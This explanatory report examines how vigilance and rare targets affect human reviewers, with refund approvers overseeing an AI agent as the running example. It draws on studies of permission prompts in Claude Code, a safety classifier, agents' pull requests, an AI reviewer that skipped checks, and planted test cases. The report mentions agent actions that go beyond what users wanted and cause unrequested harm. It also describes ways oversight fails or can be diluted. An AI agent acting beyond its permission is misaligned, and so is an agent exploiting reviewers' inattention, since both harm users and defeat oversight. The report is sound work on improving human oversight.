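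On the assumed harm values, total daily harm has fallen from about 300 units to 119, but a manager who counted only catches would see a steep decline and might blame tiredness or boredom. Timing can help distinguish adjustment to the real queue from a loss of alertness. Adjustment should happen once, over the first days or weeks, while a loss of alertness should return during each shift and lift after rest.

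### Why detection falls during a watch

Expectations from training are unlikely to explain the whole decrement, and researchers still disagree about the rest. One long-standing theory treats attention as a limited supply that watching uses up faster than it can recover. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite evidence that detection falls more steeply when a task is harder, and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. The theory also fits a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 conditions from 42 studies. In most of them, people became worse at telling signals from non-signals, with an average effect size of 0.71. (See and colleagues scaled that figure differently from the Hedges' g in the meta-analysis of prevalence, so the two are not comparable.)

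It is harder to explain why a telephone call should restore an exhausted supply, or why rewards briefly improve performance. Defenders of the theory can reply that the brain keeps an energy reserve for short bursts of effort, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient.

Other researchers think that monitoring demands too little, so people get bored and their minds wander. People report more off-task thoughts as a task goes on, and they do better when it is more varied or engaging. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. But boredom can't easily explain why harder tasks often produce steeper declines. In one study, detection fell when mental load was low or high but held steady in between, which would reconcile the two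 theories. Later work has not always replicated this result.

A compromise explanation is that people have the same amount of attention throughout but gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that this control declined along with vigilance. But Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as fairly small, and another study found no decline in control.

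A third explanation is that people demand more evidence as the watch goes on. In a 1977 review, Swets found that people consistently adopted a stricter threshold over time, and that this often explained the entire fall in detection. Parasuraman's experiments, published in 1979, suggested when sensitivity also falls. Volunteers listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the standard one, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Detections and false alarms both fell in all four conditions. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

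In a meta-analysis, See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, but some of those losses may be statistical artefacts. Suppose a volunteer's d′ stays at 3.5 but the volunteer becomes more reluctant to report a target, so that detection falls from 84% to 69% and the true false-alarm rate falls from about 0.6% to 0.1%. With 100 harmless items in each period, the researcher may well record no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero, so the researcher substitutes the same small value both times. The calculated d′ then drops by 0.5, although the volunteer's ability has not changed.

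Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for other animals, which were tempting enough to cause false alarms. In a comparison of only the targets and these tempting words, the threshold still rose over time but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that one demonstration can't rule out real losses of sensitivity in other tasks.

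An apparent rise in the threshold can instead reflect lapses of attention, because someone who stops watching for a minute makes fewer detections and fewer false alarms, just as a more cautious person would. Researchers have recently tried to separate lapses from the threshold by measuring how detection changes with signal strength. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found that the threshold became stricter, lapses increased and sensitivity fell. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues, also reports changes in threshold and lapses but not in sensitivity. The recent evidence therefore favours stricter judgement and moments of inattention over a gradual loss of the ability to recognise a signal.

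### Breaks, other tasks and shift length

Even very short breaks can help. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched Mackworth's clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, they detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In another study, people who had watched for 40 minutes reacted faster after an interruption, and faster still after a longer one.

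The evidence for rotating people between tasks is weaker. In experiments that interrupted a task with a different one, performance afterwards depended on the second task, and plain rest worked best. Switching may provide little relief if both tasks use the same mental abilities, as when an approver moves from refunds to address changes but is still comparing records on a screen.

Klein and Feltmate give no pooled estimate of how much breaks help, but Mackworth's results suggest a rough scale. If an approver lost about 10% of catches through time on task and breaks restored all of them, the company would catch at most about 2 more of the 20 bad requests each day. In the earlier calculations, moving the cut-off from its value when misses and false alarms cost the same to its value when a miss costs ten times as much caught about 8 more. Breaks cost little and don't increase false alarms the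 way a lower cut-off does, but on these figures most misses would remain.

The same experiments offer little guidance on how long a shift should be. If most of the loss happens in the first half-hour, a four-hour shift without breaks would be only slightly better than an eight-hour one. But Mackworth's longest watch was two hours, and an approver in the seventh hour may simply be tired. Vigilance also varies with time of day and sleep, so a late shift could be worse than an early one of the same length.

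### Reading at one's own pace

A refund file stays in view until the approver decides, unlike a skipped step on Mackworth's clock. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In a 1971 book, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view.

Refund requests also arrive slowly by the standards of this research. An approver who handles 1,000 in an eight-hour day sees one about every 29 seconds. In Parasuraman's analysis of earlier studies, sensitivity fell only when items came every 2.5 seconds or faster. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people can do better when they control the pace, and cite a mammography study in which readers' ability to detect cancer did not fall as they worked longer. That result may be the most relevant to refunds, since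 the readers examined still images and had real reasons to care. However, it concerns sensitivity and does not rule out a change in threshold.

The half-hour decline and the losses of sensitivity at high speed therefore apply only weakly to refund files. Colquhoun and Baddeley's finding about training probably applies better, because it depends on what people expect rather than on how briefly the signal appears.

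Lapses are still dangerous when approvers set their own pace, because an inattentive approver can keep clicking "approve". In Mackworth's clock test, a person whose mind wandered did nothing and missed the signal, whereas an approver who does nothing for a minute can still review the request afterwards. Approval work is closer to the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3, so the routine response is wrong when the rare digit appears. The digits are easy to tell apart, and Klein and Feltmate cite recent work linking errors in this test to an excessive readiness to press.

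An hourly target would make this kind of lapse more likely, because approvers who pause would fall behind and could keep up by clicking without reading. Luting approvers set their own pace may not prevent a decline over several hours, since people also catch fewer problems late in long coding sessions, as the next section describes.

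## Evidence from emails, code and agents' permission requests

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking at pictures, dots or letters. Refund approvers mostly read text, and they decide whether an AI agent may act. A few studies come closer to this work. Some varied how often people saw a fraudulent email or a suspicious line of network traffic, and others recorded how people reviewed the commands and code that AI agents proposed.

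### Fraudulent emails and network traffic

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each person handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails.

These rates are closer to those of a plausible refund queue than the 50% rate usually used for comparison. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did among players of the baggage-screening game. If that pattern held exactly, going from 5% to 1% would reduce accuracy slightly more than going from 20% to 5%. But three rates are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and at 1% each person encountered only three attacks, so a single miss changed that person's miss rate by 33 percentage points.

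In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested 24 volunteers on a simulated network-security task. The volunteers watched rows of internet addresses, each 12 digits long with a two-digit port number, and pressed a key when the newest entry exactly matched one below it. Matches appeared in 5% or 20% of updates. Volunteers missed 28% of the matches at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one.

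Nearly all of that difference came from the groups that worked quickly. When a new row appeared every 3.75 seconds, volunteers missed 44% of rare matches and 23% of common ones. When rows appeared every 7.5 seconds, they missed 11% of both. Each group had only six people, and the interaction between pace and rarity fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this is weak evidence that rarity matters little when people have enough time. The radiologists in the mammography study set their own pace and still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

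An approver in the running example has about 29 seconds for each request, compared with 7.5 seconds for the volunteers, but may have to read several tabs in a refund file. The volunteers only had to compare numbers on one screen.

Sawyer and colleagues also describe how an attacker could make real attacks a smaller share of what people review, by flooding a network with harmless traffic that automatic filters flag and people easily dismiss. The same tactic seems hardly worth the effort against a refund queue. To cut prevalence from 2% to 1% in the running example, a fraud network would have to add 1,000 harmless requests a day, most of them presumably with real orders behind them. With a d′ of 2 and misses still weighted tenfold, an approver using the best cut-off would then miss 56% of bad requests instead of 42%, or about 3 more of the 20. The extra requests might do more damage by halving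 the time available for each one.

### Emails that people can hardly tell apart

Those experiments do not settle why people miss rare attacks in text. In most visual searches, people need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items stays roughly the same. In one of the three experiments in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), however, people became worse at telling phishing (fraudulent email) from legitimate email when phishing was rare.

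This may be because people can see much of the evidence in a picture at a glance but have to read a text. Someone who expects every email to be honest may skim and so have less evidence to judge by, which would reduce sensitivity even if their standard of proof stayed the same. This is conjecture, and one experiment is weak evidence against a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons. But if the explanation applies to refunds, asking approvers to be more suspicious will not help much unless they also read more.

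In all three experiments, people detected phishing at close to the rate expected from guessing, yet they were overconfident and rated the task as easy. Under the formula for the best cut-off, an approver with such poor detection should approve almost everything. Refund approvers, however, can check a claim against order and delivery records.

How hard the work feels also seems to be a bad guide to performance. Sawyer (2015) found that people doing simulated driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks were more accurate when targets were more common, but reported a heavier workload. A refund queue with few bad requests could therefore feel easier even as the approver misses a larger share of them.

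### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest study of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its program Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the developer approves or refuses. Some commands can delete data or send passwords to a stranger, so the prompt serves much the same purpose as a refund approval card.

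Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for what it presented as a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

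Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands through its classifier, an AI system that can replace the developer's approval in what the company calls auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed.

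By those counts, the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it let through. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. A company that puts a filter in front of its approvers therefore can't count on them to catch what the filter misses.

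### Why the testers approved it

The 86% miss rate is far higher than in most of the search experiments, but rarity may not be the main cause. Every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, and no comparison group saw such commands often, so it is unclear how many testers would have approved the command if they had already seen five like it.

The testers also had less reason to refuse than a real developer. The files were not theirs and the environment existed only for the study, so some may have noticed the danger and decided it did not matter. They thought they were there to write code, so each prompt interrupted their work, whereas a refund approver's main job is to check requests. But the radiologists in the mammography study knew they were looking for cancer too, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

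Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with roughly 1.4 for the radiologists in the clinic. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups of people. A clearly dangerous command should be much easier to recognise than an early cancer, so the low d′ suggests that most testers either did not read the command or did not care, rather than that they read it carefully and missed the danger. If everyone who read the command refused it, only about one tester in seven read it.

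The fall from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous. People could have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing fifty of them, which would be a low-prevalence effect. They could also have tired or lost concentration, as people do in long monitoring tasks.

The testers who met the command late may also have been different people from those who met it early. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned when the command appeared, and someone who reads every prompt works more slowly and may never reach the fiftieth. Suppose half of the testers never read prompts and catch nothing, the other half catch 34%, and neither half changes during a session. Early commands would reach both halves equally, so the catch rate would be 17%. For the rate to fall to 5% among late commands, about 85% of the testers who got that far would have to be non-readers. That is a large shift, so a change in who was left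 probably does not explain the whole drop, but it could explain part of it.

A better experiment would randomly assign testers to two groups and make one prompt in ten dangerous for one group and one in a hundred for the other. Everyone would see the same dangerous command at the hundredth prompt. Both groups would have answered the same number of prompts by then, so tiredness would affect them about equally, and any difference in refusals would come mainly from how often they had seen dangerous prompts before.

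Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. The testers' miss rate was high enough to limit how much this matters. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss 59%. The comparison with the classifier deserves more doubt, because the classifier is built to detect clear danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

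That kind of mistake is closer to refund fraud. A command to erase a database looks dangerous, but an $80 refund for a broken lamp looks ordinary, and whether it is bad depends on facts that aren't in the proposal. Approvers could therefore do worse than the testers on the requests that matter most, even if they read every card.

Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Developers who work on the most sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm however carefully they read the requests.

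### Refusing 3% of prompts and 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. In an earlier post, the company put the figure at 93% and called the problem "approval fatigue".

An approval rate is very weak evidence of how well someone reviews requests. In the running example, a perfect approver would approve 98% of requests. An approver who refuses 3%, or 30 a day, might catch all 20 bad requests and wrongly stop 10 honest customers. But someone who refused 30 requests at random would catch fewer than one bad request a day on average. A manager who saw only the 97% approval rate could not tell these two approvers apart. The planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

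Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users refuse 39% of these plans. So the 3% figure does not reflect a general habit of agreeing with the AI.

People may refuse plans more often than prompts because they read plans more carefully. Prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, while a decision on a plan covers the whole task. Plans may also deserve refusal more often. A developer may send back a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature. If a large share of plans need changes, people would refuse more of them both because refusal is more often the right decision and because the low-prevalence effect would be weaker. Since the two refusal rates come from different kinds of decision, comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to attention and how much to prevalence.

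Many developers also turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A refund approver usually cannot turn off the queue, but clicking "approve" on every card has the same effect and leaves a record that makes it look as if someone had checked.

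### Reviewers who approve more of an agent's code

Evidence about longer periods comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. An AI agent can submit a pull request, which proposes a change to a program, and a person reviews the change before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months.

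They divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. About half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the later half, 28% approved a smaller share, and the rest did not change.

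Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation best, meaning that reviewers inspected less after many good experiences. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a request spent waiting for someone to open it.

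Another explanation is that the agents' code got better. The companies behind the four main agents all updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If later code contained fewer mistakes, reviewers were right to approve more of it. They would also have had less to comment on, even if they read every line, so the fall in comments does not distinguish the two explanations as well as the paper suggests.

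Several checks narrow the possibilities without settling the question:

- **Code written by people.** In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of those by human programmers in the same projects. By June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often. General leniency would have raised both rates, but better agents would have raised only one.
- **Size.** The typical change did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply approving shorter ones. A change can stay the same length and contain fewer mistakes.
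- **Experience and date.** Approval rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is the best evidence against better code, because an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. But a person's experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so received better code than beginners did.

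Better code would not be entirely reassuring either, because the experiments on prevalence suggest that reviewers would miss a larger share of bad changes as those became rarer. Similarly, if a company improved its refund agent, approvers would have good reason to approve more requests, but they might also miss a larger share of the bad ones.

To find out, Yu and colleagues would have needed to know which changes were bad. A refund company eventually learns about some bad refunds through warehouse inspections and payment disputes. If approvals rise while the share of approved refunds that later prove fraudulent stays the same or falls, better proposals are a reasonable explanation. If both rise, the approvers have probably become less careful or the fraudsters more skilful.

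### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Some companies may use a second AI system to check the agent's proposals, as Anthropic does with its classifier. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how one such reviewer responded to information about error rates. Lijo notes that the results come from a single AI model and are not direct evidence about people.

The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings, and could look up the original numbers one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

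When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model followed this arithmetic closely. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At a stated rate of 2% it usually looked up none, and at 10% or more it always looked up all nine.

In the next test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewing model caught all 12. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Lijo reports this as errors in 22.5% of briefs, but the miss rate is 75%. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped, as the model still missed 7 errors. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

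The reviewer missed errors only when it skipped checks. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The approver in the earlier example, who would recognise a manipulated refund but never opens the conversation, also skips the necessary check. However, that approver had learned from experience which tabs were worth opening, while the model relied on a rate stated in its instructions. People who looked for weapons in X-ray images hardly adjusted their search when researchers told them the chance of a target, so there is little reason to expect approvers to respond to a stated rate as strongly as this model did.

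The experiment changed only the stated error rate and kept the true rate at 30%, so it did not test whether rarity itself makes an AI reviewer miss more. In the part of the experiment where errors really were rare, almost no briefs contained one. At a refund company, if an AI reviewer's instructions still give last year's fraud rate after fraud has increased tenfold, the reviewer may skip the records that would expose the increase.

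### How close each study comes to refund approval

No study in the table varied how often an AI agent's proposals were bad, so the size of the low-prevalence effect in an approval queue remains an inference. It is inferred from experiments that varied how often people met a bad item in other tasks. Two studies did have people approve an agent's proposals, with permission prompts and with code, but at rates of bad proposals that the studies did not vary.

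| Study | What it shares with refund approval | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks in clerical email** (Sawyer and Hancock) | Reading messages; office work; attack rates of 1%, 5% and 20% | An agent's proposal to approve; more than three attacks per person at the lowest rate |
| **Matching internet addresses** (Sawyer and colleagues) | Comparing records on a screen; rates of 5% and 20% | Control over the pace; judgement about whether a claim is true; groups larger than six |
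| **Sorting phishing from honest email** (Sarno and Neider) | Reading text to detect deception; a comparison of different rates | Order records to check claims against; people who could do the task well |
| **Permission prompts** (Anthropic) | Approving or refusing an agent's actions; one rare bad request among many harmless ones | A comparison with frequent bad requests; real losses; testers whose main job was checking |
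| **Agents' code on GitHub** (Yu and colleagues) | Real work over months; repeated review of an agent's proposals | Knowledge of which proposals were bad; a known or controlled prevalence |
| **AI reviewer of financial briefs** (Lijo) | Checking an AI system's work against records; a cost for each check | Human reviewers; a test of rare errors |

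## Planting known bad requests in the queue

A company can put a known bad request into the queue and see whether the approver stops it. Evans and her colleagues did much the same with mammograms, and Anthropic did it with dangerous commands, both to measure misses. Planted cases also make bad requests more common for the approver, which might help the approver catch more of the real ones. The two uses conflict, because a company should plant only a few cases a day to measure the miss rate without changing it, but needs many more to change how approvers work.

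### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Many airports plant fictitious weapons with a system called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works. The system sometimes takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from its library and merges it with the X-ray of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness so that the weapon seems to lie among the real contents. When the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. It also records the share of planted weapons that each screener catches. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

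There is little public evidence that the system helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have had better training or newer machines. The United States classifies its performance data, so outside researchers can't tell how well the system works there.

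Screeners typically catch 80–90% of planted weapons, and they caught 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. This score is a good estimate of how often they catch real weapons only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that planted targets can change how people search. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, review seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried in their 2007 baggage study. The only one that increased detection of rare targets interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common.

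*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which people practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a target, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among these. Half of the bags in the bursts contained a target, and people received feedback on them. People missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts seem to have lowered the decision threshold without making people better at recognising weapons.

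In the 2013 study of airport screeners by Wolfe and colleagues, the threshold stayed lower after the set with many banned objects. Sensitivity also rose, though practice may explain part of the increase. Evans and her colleagues saw the same two changes in cytologists.

In a refund queue, ten bursts of 40 would add 400 requests to the daily 1,000, or more than three hours of work at 29 seconds each. It would take less time to show people many examples before a shift starts, as Wolfe suggested in Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the effect's duration at a few dozen trials, which would take an approver about half an hour. The effect lasted longer among the people who judged skin lesions, so a burst before the shift may still be worth testing.

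### Targets scattered through the task

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered planted targets work as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. About half of the students saw the extra displays in a single burst in the middle, and half of these displays contained a T. The other students saw them scattered at random, and all of them contained a T, which raised overall prevalence to 25%. After each extra display, the students saw for three seconds whether it had contained a T, with a red circle around the letter if it had.

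Both methods increased detection of the real targets by about the same amount. The students also took longer to answer "absent" (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8), and false alarms stayed around 1–2%. Unlike bursts, scattered cases let a company follow an approver's performance through the day without setting aside time.

The benefit can be limited to the kind of target that was planted. In the second experiment, which used Ts and Os, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os when the planted targets were all Ts, and the reverse was true when they were all Os. When the researchers planted both letters, students found more real targets of both kinds.

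In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students while 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. The detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. Most of the gain came from a drop in the share of targets that the students never looked at, from 18% to 12.5%. Planting changed which shapes the students looked at, but not how many.

The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. Some of the 81 students learned the answer after each planted target, while the others could not tell planted displays from real ones. Planted targets helped both groups, with no reliable difference in the gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

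Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it found 75% of the real targets overall, compared with 68% in the other group. That gap is weak evidence because it was not reliably larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets than in the part without them, where neither group got feedback. The feedback group may simply have been better at the task. Detection of the less frequently planted letter improved only with feedback, but this result was significant only on a one-sided test. Becker and colleagues suggest that feedback makes people notice the planted targets they missed. Without it, a missed target can't change anyone's impression of how common targets are.

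### Where false alarms come from

The results from Becker and colleagues do not establish that scattering planted cases through a queue catches more fraud without wrongly flagging more honest customers. Their task used Ts and Ls, which anyone can tell apart by looking directly at them. False alarms were so rare that lowering the threshold would add hardly any, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate sensitivity or the threshold in the usual way.

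*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* used a harder task. Students looked for faint disks with blurred edges, which stood for malignant tumours, and had to ignore disks with sharp edges. Real targets appeared on 4% of the images. The researchers added about 71 planted targets for every 100 real images, which raised prevalence to 44%, and told the students why. The students probably found more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the students' ability to tell targets from other disks did not improve. The comparison is imperfect because the students without planted targets worked in pairs, with a third person settling disagreements. Only 14 students did the initial searching. Still, false alarms also rose in the 2007 baggage study.

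The harm from planting bad requests in a refund queue therefore probably depends on the kind of evidence. If a customer says a parcel never arrived but the delivery record shows a signature, an approver who opens the record will rarely misread it. Planted non-delivery claims could lead the approver to open more delivery records without refusing many more honest customers. A crease in a returned dress is harder to judge, like a blurred disk, so planting many cases of wardrobing would probably lead the approver to refuse more honest customers along with the dishonest ones.

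### Feedback that makes targets seem common

Feedback after every decision usually makes the low-prevalence effect larger, but Becker's students received none on the real displays. Every scattered planted case contained a target, so feedback on those cases could only make targets seem more common. Caruso and colleagues explain the bursts similarly, saying that people who get feedback only during bursts use them to judge how common targets are in the whole task.

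Planted cases would also change which mistakes an approver hears about. In the earlier example of one-sided feedback, the approver heard complaints from 18 wrongly refused customers a day but learned of less than one bad refund. If the company planted 89 cases a day and the approver missed 42% of them, the approver would also learn of about 37 misses a day.

### False reports of misses

Researchers have also used false feedback to make targets seem more common or misses seem more frequent. In a 2012 letter-search experiment, Schwark and three colleagues told participants they had missed a target on 20% of the displays that contained none. Participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also won points for correct answers and lost points for mistakes, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

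*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested false feedback without points. Sixty volunteers with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Four times during the task, one group read that most people missed 20% of the cancers but that its members were missing about 40%. A second group read that its members were missing about 16%, and a third received no feedback. Favorable feedback made no difference, but the group given unfavorable feedback missed fewer cancers than the others and raised more false alarms, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

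In a second experiment, the researchers told people that their misses and false alarms were worse than average, hoping to reduce both. These participants raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, and the fall in their misses was not statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but its results give a company no reason to copy the method.

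The main objection to false feedback is that it requires an employer to lie to staff about their work. Approvers who discovered the lie would have good reason to distrust accurate reports later. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* told its students about the planted targets, on the grounds that deceiving radiologists in a real clinic would be impossible.

Approvers would also learn the wrong lessons from false feedback about individual refunds. They are still learning what fraud looks like, whereas people searching for a letter T already know its shape. Schwark's method would mislabel about 190 honest requests a day as fraud. If one of them came with a blurred photograph, the approver might learn to refuse blurred photographs. Planted cases have neither problem, because the company can announce that it uses them and every message about them is true.

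### Raising prevalence from 2% to 10%

No one seems to have tested planted cases on refund approvers, so the effects in this example are calculated. Adding n planted cases to the daily queue gives 20 + n bad requests out of 1,000 + n. Raising the share of bad requests to 10% takes about 89 planted cases.

The approver then sees 109 bad requests among 1,089, and more than four in five of the bad ones are planted. Reviewing the planted requests at 29 seconds each takes about 43 minutes a day, not counting feedback.

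Whether planting bad requests is worthwhile depends on the approver's cut-off. The table compares an approver who starts at the best cut-off for the real queue with one whose cut-off is too strict because of one-sided complaints, as in the earlier example. It assumes that planting has no effect on search, that d′ stays at 2 and that the approver adjusts the cut-off fully to the new prevalence. A miss does ten units of harm and a false alarm does one.

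| | Cut-off | Real bad requests missed | Honest customers stopped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best cut-off, no planted cases** | 1.79 | 8 | 36 | 119 |
| **Best cut-off, then 89 planted cases** | 0.95 | 3 | 168 | 198 |
| **Too strict, no planted cases** | 2.70 | 15 | 3 | 155 |
| **Too strict, then 89 planted cases** | 1.85 | 9 | 31 | 120 |

Planting known bad requests nearly halves the strict approver's misses and reduces total harm by almost a quarter. For the approver who already had the best threshold, it prevents five more bad refunds a day but increases total harm by two-thirds. A company should therefore estimate both error rates before it starts, and check refusals as well as misses afterwards. Real approvers would probably shift their thresholds less than the table assumes, since people tend to adjust only part of the way.

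An ideal approver who knew about the planted requests would keep the same threshold for rejecting a request. Approving a planted request loses no money, so only the real prevalence of 2% should matter. Yet the students who knew why the researchers had added targets apparently lowered their threshold. People seem to respond to how often they see targets, even when they know that many are planted.

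Planting could do more good if it changed which tabs the approver opens. In the earlier example of a refund file, the approver missed about 8 of the 20 bad requests, mostly because they didn't open the tab with the evidence. Suppose planted cases of all three kinds lead the approver to open every delivery record and half of the conversations. Misses would fall to about 5 a day without any change in the threshold. An hourly target would have to allow time for the extra reading.

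### Estimating the miss rate

Suppose a company plants 40 bad requests and the approvers let 12 through. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but with only 40 cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

The usual measure of uncertainty is a 95% interval, the range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from about 18% to 45%. If the true rate were 18%, reviewers would miss about 30% or more in only a few sets of 40, and if it were 45%, they would miss about 30% or less almost as rarely. For the 20 real bad requests a day, the interval means between 4 and 9 misses.

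Planting four times as many cases makes the interval only about half as wide. With 48 misses out of 160 planted cases, the estimated miss rate is still 30%, and the interval narrows to about 23–38%.

Scores for individual approvers are much less reliable. If five approvers share the 40 cases, each gets eight. Even if all five have a true miss rate of 30%, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will miss four or more. If a company retrained every approver who missed that many, as airports do with low-scoring screeners, it would often pick someone who had just been unlucky. It should combine several months of results before judging anyone.

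The number of planted cases can also change the miss rate the company is trying to measure. If 89 planted cases a day make approvers more willing to reject requests, the measured miss rate applies to a queue with 10% bad requests, and misses may rise again when the planting stops. To measure the ordinary queue, the company could plant two cases a day for 20 working days. That also provides 40 cases, but raises prevalence only from 2% to 2.2%.

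### Planted requests that look real

Planted cases that look artificial make approvers seem better than they are. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport's projection system. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

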